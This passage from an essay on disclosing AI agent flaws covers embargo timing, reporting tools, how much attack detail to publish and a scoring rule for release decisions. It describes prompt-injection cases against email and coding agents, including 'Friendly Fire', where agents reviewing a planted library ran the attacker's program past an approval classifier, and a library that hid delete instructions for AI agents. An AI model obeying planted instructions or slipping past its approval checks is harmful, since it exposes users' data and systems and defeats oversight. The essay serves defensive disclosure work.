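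Two of the rules matter for attack classes. The first lets Anthropic raise the final level if a jailbreak exploits something fundamental that will take a long time to patch, so the lack of a fix can make a report more urgent. The second gives a technique the full score on the last question if it is already public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so publishing a technique can raise its severity even if neither it nor the model has changed. The draft doesn't cover an assistant that sends unauthorized messages, because nobody has used the model to hack anything.

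### One report for many vendors

An author who finds the same weakness in ten products may have to fill in ten forms. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Eight coordinated with other organizations in some way, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

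Their answer is FLARE-AI, an open-source tool released in July 2026. A reporter fills in one form, with six required fields and up to 30 in all, and the tool produces a report in a standard machine-readable format. The reporter can download the report or have the tool send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as any conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A weakness in the email assistant's design would qualify even if it had not harmed anyone.

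The tool is less helpful for deciding whom to tell. It selects recipients automatically when the reporter names a particular model as the affected system, but an author who reports an attack class may be able to name only a design, and would then have to choose recipients by hand.

FLARE-AI's link to CERT/CC could fill that gap. The tool can send a report to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating disclosure between companies. Carnegie Mellon University says its experts will review each report and arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators if they see a reason to. They can also assign CVE identifiers and publish notes about a flaw, so customers might hear of it even if a vendor said nothing.

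It isn't yet known whether this works in practice. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations and watched security researchers use prototypes to report flaws they had already found. Their study can show that the form is usable, but they leave it to future work to measure whether more people report flaws or whether reports are handled faster. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the tool but point out that it depends on AI companies choosing to engage.

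*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed adapting coordinated disclosure to AI problems that aren't security vulnerabilities. Members of the group behind FLARE-AI tried out such ideas with hundreds of participants at the DEF CON hacking conference, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presented a paper by 34 authors that asked developers to support outside researchers. The paper's proposals included a center to coordinate disclosure and protection from lawsuits and account bans for people who test in good faith, according to Stanford HAI. That protection is still needed because, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn, testing a model for harmful outputs breaks its developer's usage policies, and promises not to sue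 may not clearly cover jailbreaks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers for four changes now:

- NDAs should cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. They should also allow reports to governments and other affected developers.
- Developers should publish their criteria for severity, ideally with a right of appeal to an independent expert.
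- Reporting routes should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
- Developers should regularly share jailbreaks and defenses with one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already has an agreement for this among its members.

Later, they want an independent organization to receive reports, grade them, warn all affected developers at once under a limited embargo, and then help the finder publish. It would also pay bounties funded by the developers and publish statistics such as how long each fix took.

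The first change would be the most help to researchers who write architecture-based analyses, because they can usually make their case in general terms. The independent organization would solve the problem of separate forms, but it might hold a large collection of attacks that still work. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that any central store of flaws could attract attackers, and they designed FLARE-AI not to keep reports by default. The plan also assumes that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. That may not be true of a weakness in a design, and without a fix there would be no time to a fix to record. It might be more useful to record how long a vendor took to restrict what its agent can do.

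### Setting an embargo that no patch will end

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that security embargoes usually last a few months, during which the finder can still warn other affected parties privately. Bargury wants researchers to publish injections immediately. They disagree less than it seems, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave are mostly discussing jailbreaks that a company can block, and Bargury agrees that disclosure helps when a vendor can fix the flaw. An attack class on agents needs both approaches, because some defenses can be finished within months but a vendor will never finish the rest.

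So the embargo should depend on a change that the vendor can complete. The operator of the email assistant could add an approval step within weeks, and a three-month embargo could protect users while it does. But the operator can't say when its model will stop treating false emails as true, so waiting three months for that would leave users no safer.

Guan's case shows how long this can take. According to Lyons, he reported his finding to Anthropic in October 2025, received the bounty in November, and was paid by GitHub in March 2026. He published in April, about six months after the first report. By then Anthropic had blocked one command and GitHub had said it was exploring restrictions. In the replies Guan quotes, neither company gave a date for removing the underlying exposure. Waiting another month might have produced another small change, but he had no reason to expect more.

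Repeated patches can also delay publication indefinitely. Each time Anthropic fixed one of Meged's findings, he searched next where the fix had moved the boundary. If an author started a new 90-day embargo after every bypass, four rounds would take 360 days, and there could be a fifth. It would be better to set one deadline for the whole class, counted from the first report, and to withhold only the details of the latest bypass if the vendor needs more time to fix it.

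Meged learned from the patches, and attackers can do the same wherever a vendor develops its software in public. The first vendor to change its harness may therefore reveal the weakness to people who attack the others. This is a reason to warn all the vendors at the same time and agree on one date. If the author tells one vendor on 1 January, a second on 1 March and a third on 1 May, and promises each 90 days, the last embargo ends on 30 July. The first vendor may have published its fix by the end of March, four months earlier.

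But a longer list of recipients makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking the report, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

for *n* recipients. That is about 10% for five recipients, 33% for 20 and 64% for 50. The 2% is invented, but with any similar figure an author who warns 50 companies should prepare for early publication. It may be safer to send the full report to the few companies with the most users and to CERT/CC, and to send smaller operators only the advice on what to restrict.

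Other people may find the weakness during the embargo, and the longer the embargo lasts, the less the author can assume that nobody else knows. After Guan reported the problem in Anthropic's code-review agent, Meged reported several problems in Claude Code Action, a closely related agent. Microsoft's threat-intelligence team also found that Anthropic's GitHub agent could expose secrets when it processed untrusted text. The flaws weren't necessarily the same, but several skilled teams were examining the same kind of design.

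If an attack class is already public, the author has no reason to delay the general argument and needs an embargo only for results on named products. A new class calls for more care. If the author reports it to three makers of email assistants on 1 September, a 90-day embargo ends on 30 November. The author could ask each company by early October what it plans to change and when. If one needs two more weeks to release an approval step, waiting is reasonable. If another says only that its next model will be more resistant, or doesn't reply, the author should keep to the date. If criminals start using the attack in October, people who use the assistants need a warning then, even if no vendor has finished its changes.

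## Deciding what to publish and what to leave out

When an embargo ends, the author still has to decide how much to publish. A paper about the email assistant could describe only the weakness in the assistant's design, or it could also include all the attack emails that worked and the program that wrote them.

### Six levels of detail

| Level | What defenders use it for | What attackers gain | What reviewers lose without it |
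|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Deciding whether an agent should have a feature at all | Very little, if it is common knowledge | The premises of the argument |
| Attack class | Choosing which permission to restrict | A direction to search in | The prediction, and so any way to refute it |
| Success rates | Judging how urgent a change is | A sense of which attacks are worth the effort | Evidence of how often the attacks work |
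| Affected products | Finding out whether they are exposed | A list of targets | The chance to test the same version |
| Payloads | Checking that a particular fix works | A working attack to reuse or vary | Exact replication |
| Attack code | Retesting after every change | New attacks in bulk | A check on how hard the authors searched |

A success rate means little unless the author also reports how hard the attackers tried. tairc's *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual* cites a 2025 experiment in which NIST researchers tried to hijack an agent in simulated tasks. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, and the strongest one they developed for the agent's model worked 81% of the time. Attackers can learn little from an overall rate, but they could use a breakdown by wording to choose which wording to copy.

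Customers can't easily search for a flaw or its fix if a paper identifies the affected product only as "a leading coding agent". eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released mitigations after researchers found flaws in their coding agents. Anthropic's flaw also got a CVE number.

Withholding payloads mainly makes replication harder. A second team could write its own emails from a description of the class. If those worked, they would be better evidence for the class than resending the originals, because the result wouldn't depend on one team's wording. But if they failed, nobody could tell whether the authors had exaggerated or the second team was less skilled. A failure with the original emails is informative, because if emails picked at random from the collection really succeed 6% of the time, 50 attempts on the same version would all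 fail only about 4.5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰).

### Withholding payloads without losing the evidence

Failure-First's *Should We Publish AI Attacks We Discover?* describes the publication policy of a small project that tests AI systems for jailbreaks and related failures. The project publishes families of attacks and statistics about them, but keeps the prompts private. For its attack-generating program, it reported what kinds of attack the program produced but withheld the code and the starting prompts.

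That policy works better for reporting a general pattern than for reporting a negative result. Failure-First also reports that the program couldn't discover the project's own new attack families. The program produced only 39 attacks over four generations, so a longer run or different starting prompts might have found them. Outsiders can't check this without the material Failure-First withheld.

tairc suggests publishing an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property. It would set out what the tested system includes, what the attacker can do, which situations the tests covered, how the testers scored the results, how well the system still did its ordinary work, and which risks remain. The exact payloads and full logs would go into a restricted record, and the vendor would get whatever it needs to reproduce the failure.

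tairc also recommends recording how far each attack got, instead of only whether it worked. Suppose the authors of the email-assistant paper send 200 emails. The model ignores 150 of them, drafts a message without trying to send it in 20 cases, and tries to send one in the other 30. The harness blocks 18 of those, and 12 go out. A designer learns from these numbers that the harness stops 60% of attempted messages, and an attacker learns nothing about what to write.

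An author could use a restricted record to hide embarrassing results, so tairc requires the public report to disclose any serious failure, including the affected version, whether the harmful action was completed, and whether the vendor has fixed the problem. It also calls for independent reviewers to have access to the restricted record. An author could also publish a hash of the file containing all 200 emails, so that anyone who later received the file could confirm that nobody had removed the failures.

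Researchers should sometimes withhold some of their attacks even from the vendor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week test of auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks the coding agent's commands so that the user doesn't have to. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic some attacks that had beaten the classifier and kept another set back. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the held-back attacks that the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. If Apollo had handed over every attack, Anthropic could have blocked just those examples, and nobody would have known whether the fix worked against the rest of the class. Readers still have to rely on Anthropic's account, because neither set is public.

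Authors can also release different levels at different times. ITPro's *Claude Code flaws left AI tool wide open to hackers* reports that Check Point, a security company, told Anthropic about three flaws over several months and published the details after Anthropic fixed them. An attack class has no comparable point at which it is fixed, but its author can publish the class and a defense first, name the product once its maker has restricted it, and keep the payloads private while they still work.

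Whatever the author withholds, the paper should pair each attack class with a change that operators can make, and give evidence that the change works. Anthropic's research suggests that people are poor at the obvious safeguard for the email assistant, which is to have the user approve every message. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with a coding agent and replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The share who refused was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. These testers were paid to work on somebody else's project, so they may have been less careful than people guarding their own mail. Still, an approval step that appears only for unfamiliar recipients would probably catch more than one that appears for every reply, though the author should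 test it before recommending it.

### Could someone else reproduce a Failure-First score?

Failure-First has published a scoring rule, called the D-Score, for deciding how much of a finding to release. An assessor gives the finding 0 to 3 points on each of four scales and adds them up:

D-Score = specificity + reproducibility + number of systems affected + lack of a defense.

The author should publish in full if the total is 0 to 3, and withhold prompts and other operational details if it is 4 to 6. If it is 7 to 9, the author should inform vendors, standards bodies and regulators before publishing. If it is 10 to 12, the author should publish nothing.

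The project designed the rule, illustrated it with five of its own findings, and hasn't measured whether different assessors agree. Two assessors could both follow the published criteria and still score the email-assistant class differently. One could give it 1 for specificity, 1 for reproducibility because an expert could reproduce it with some effort, 3 for its wide scope, and 1 for defense because an approval step helps, for a total of 6. The other could give it the same scores for specificity and scope, but 2 for reproducibility because any software engineer could write such an email, and 3 for defense because nobody can fix the model completely. That total is 9, which means the second assessor has to wait for vendors and the first doesn't.

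Failure-First's rule for handling disagreements would not catch this disagreement. Under the rule, assessors must discuss any scale on which their scores differ by more than two points, and on a scale from 0 to 3 that only happens when one gives 0 and the other gives 3. One assessor could give 1 on all four scales and the other 3, for totals of 4 and 12, without having to discuss anything.

Failure-First's own scores vary as well. A finding about unreliable jailbreak detectors scores 2 points in the document that defines the rule but 1 in the project's later essay on research ethics. The project's article on publishing attacks lists five factors instead of four, and only that list includes novelty.

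The rule is particularly awkward for architecture-based analyses. A weakness that affects every agent and has no known defense gets 6 points before its author describes any attack, so leaving out details can never lower the score enough to allow full publication. One of Failure-First's own impossibility results scored 6. The project published it openly anyway, sensibly reasoning that it was no use to attackers, and lists this scoring problem among the rule's limitations. Another finding scored 10, which under the rule means publishing nothing, but the project judged a general description of it publishable.

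Applying a score consistently is difficult too. In another assessment, Failure-First recommended telling vendors about a jailbreak technique before publishing its mechanism or success rates. That assessment is public and contains the mechanism and an overall success rate. The project may have told the vendors first, but it gives no sign of this. Authors can easily make the same mistake in an ethics section by revealing details while explaining what they have withheld. The four scales are still useful as questions for authors to answer in words, because a reviewer can dispute written answers more easily than a total score.

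### What "Friendly Fire" claimed and released

On 8 July 2026, the AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, published an attack called "Friendly Fire" in a technical exploit brief and a policy brief. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf planted material in a copy of an ordinary open-source library and asked coding agents to check it for security problems. The agents ran the attacker's program instead. The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both set to let a classifier approve commands. The researchers had written the material for one Claude model, and it worked unchanged on two other Claude models and on GPT-5.5.

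Milanov and Khlaaf attribute the failure to the models' inability to tell untrusted data from instructions, which they call an inherent limitation. In the exploit brief, they write that they believe nobody can fix this limitation at the level of the model. The experiment fits that view but can't establish it because, like the 2026 competition, it didn't include a model designed to separate data from instructions for comparison.

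In the policy brief, the AI Now Institute goes further and states that any mitigation now in common use "will fail to protect against this attack". The researchers tested only agents whose commands a classifier approves. They argue that attackers could escape from a sandbox, citing two earlier flaws in Claude Code's sandbox, but they didn't attempt an escape. They also argue that people stop reading approval requests carefully, which Anthropic's study supports, but they didn't test human approval against this attack. Their warning against giving untrusted data to any agent that can run arbitrary code suggests a defense, because an agent that can only read files couldn't have run the attacker's program.

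Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* quotes Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, who accepts that the weakness is architectural and that training won't remove it, but rejects the conclusion that AI is unsuited to defensive work. He thinks that the danger comes from combining untrusted data, the power to run commands and access to sensitive systems in one process, and that operators can separate the three.

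The claim about models became firmer as others repeated it. The Hacker News (2026) summarized it as saying that a model update cannot fix the problem. Vaughan (2026) then quoted the news site's sentence and attributed it to the researchers, without their "we believe". Authors can't prevent this, but they can put a claim's limits in the same sentence as the claim, where people who copy it are more likely to keep them.

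The exploit brief names the products, models and version numbers, reproduces the planted text and explains what each added file was for. A public repository has the instructions for repeating the attack. The researchers replaced the harmful program with a harmless one and offer the original to AI labs and researchers on request. This precaution probably protects users less than it seems to, because attackers can get harmful programs elsewhere. The new part of the work was a way to make a security agent run one, and that method is in the brief and partly reprinted in The Hacker News.

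The openness does let other people repeat the test. But Milanov and Khlaaf say only that they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", without giving the number of attempts or failures. A team that tried 20 times and succeeded once wouldn't know whether it had confirmed or contradicted their result.

They contacted Anthropic and OpenAI and offered to help them reproduce the attack, although it fell outside both companies' disclosure policies. They don't say which company they told first, how long before publication, or whether either replied.

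On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode, the setting Friendly Fire had exploited, would become the default on several plans a week later. The announcement doesn't mention Friendly Fire. It reports tests by the company Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, including Sonnet 5, which Friendly Fire had successfully attacked.

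Both results may be right. Trajectory Labs used a later version of Claude Code, and its attacks came through a web browser rather than a software library. Its testers had developed the attacks against an older model and didn't adapt them to the new ones. The 720 attempts were ten repeats of 72 scenarios, and repeats of one scenario aren't independent. Counting each scenario once, zero successes in 72 is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4% on similar scenarios. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, welcomed the figures but asked for more independent confirmation. Anyone can try Friendly Fire on the newer version, but outsiders can't repeat Trajectory Labs' test because its scenarios aren't public.

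### The email-assistant paper, level by level

Suppose the authors of the email-assistant paper used their own accounts, filled with invented appointments, and 12 of their 200 emails got a calendar sent to an outsider. They told the assistant's maker, which has since added an approval step for unfamiliar recipients. They could then decide as follows:

- **Weakness:** Publish it in full. It is already in MITRE's catalogue, and other makers need the premises to see whether their products share it.
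- **Attack class:** Publish it together with the approval step, and report how many ordinary tasks the assistant still completes with that step in place. This class is well known. If it were new, the authors would first have to estimate whether defenses could arrive in time to offset the extra attacks.
- **Success rate:** Publish 12 out of 200, with the dates, the version and how the authors chose the emails. If the emails are a fair sample of their kind, the true rate is probably between about 3.5% and 10%. Leave out which wordings worked best.
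- **Product:** Name it and the affected versions, because users need to know whether to update. If the maker had done nothing by the end of the embargo, the authors should still name it, since users can disconnect their mail.
- **Payloads:** Keep all 200 emails out of the paper. Reviewers should be able to see them, and so should researchers who agree to test only on accounts they own. The maker should get enough to reproduce the failure, with some held back for a retest.
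- **Attack code:** Withhold any program that wrote or revised the emails. Report which model it used and how many revisions it made, so that readers can judge how hard the authors tried.

The abstract should make the same distinctions. The authors can write that training alone can't guarantee that such an assistant will ignore a stranger's request, and that one product failed in 12 of 200 tests. Saying that email assistants are impossible to secure would go too far, because the argument doesn't cover the harness and the authors' own approval step may stop most of these messages. Calling a weakness unfixable when the proof covers only the model is probably the most tempting mistake in this kind of paper.

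Cautious authors can also publish too little detail. If they wrote only that some assistants sometimes mishandle some emails, attackers would learn nothing, but operators would not know what to change and reviewers could not check the claim for errors.

### What authors owe readers after publication

Decisions about what to publish depend on facts that will change. Failure-First recommends reconsidering a finding when a new defense appears, when someone else publishes the same result, when the affected systems become more or less widely used, when an attack causes harm, or after a year. Friendly Fire met one of these conditions within weeks. In July the attack affected only people who had chosen an automatic mode, but from August many Claude Code users had that mode by default. Even if the attack no longer works, the original description of who is exposed is out of date.

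Corrections should be visible and dated. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, described an attack by the researcher Johann Rehberger, who said it worked 80% of the time. Willison first presented it as prompt injection. Three days later he added a note crediting a reader who pointed out that the model never followed any instructions planted by the attacker. The attack had exploited the environment where the agent ran its code. This distinction matters to defenders because a filter that looks for planted instructions could miss such an attack. Willison left his original text in place, so people who had relied on it can see what changed.

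The authors should also record new defenses, including the version and who tested it. If the maker of the email assistant releases a new model, the authors could resend the 200 emails to it. If none succeeded, that would show that the model resists those emails, but it would be weaker evidence that the model resists the whole class. New emails would be a better test, because the maker may have trained the model on the ones it received.

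Watching for attackers is harder because users may not see the signs. In May 2026, the developer of a Java testing library hid an instruction in its output telling AI agents to delete work, apparently as a protest against AI coding. Jacobs reports in *A Java library just tried to trick AI coding agents* that anyone watching the output on screen would have seen nothing. Another developer, Ramon Batllet, noticed the instruction and raised it publicly. The library's author then documented what the code did. Researchers who publish an attack paper can search public code and security advisories for similar cases and give readers an address for reporting others.

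Researchers can't search private mailboxes for attack emails like theirs. Only the assistant's maker could do that, so before publishing, the researchers could ask the maker to count the messages the assistant's approval step stops and to tell them if the number rises. If attackers do start using the class, users need to know which setting to change more urgently than they need another paper about it.
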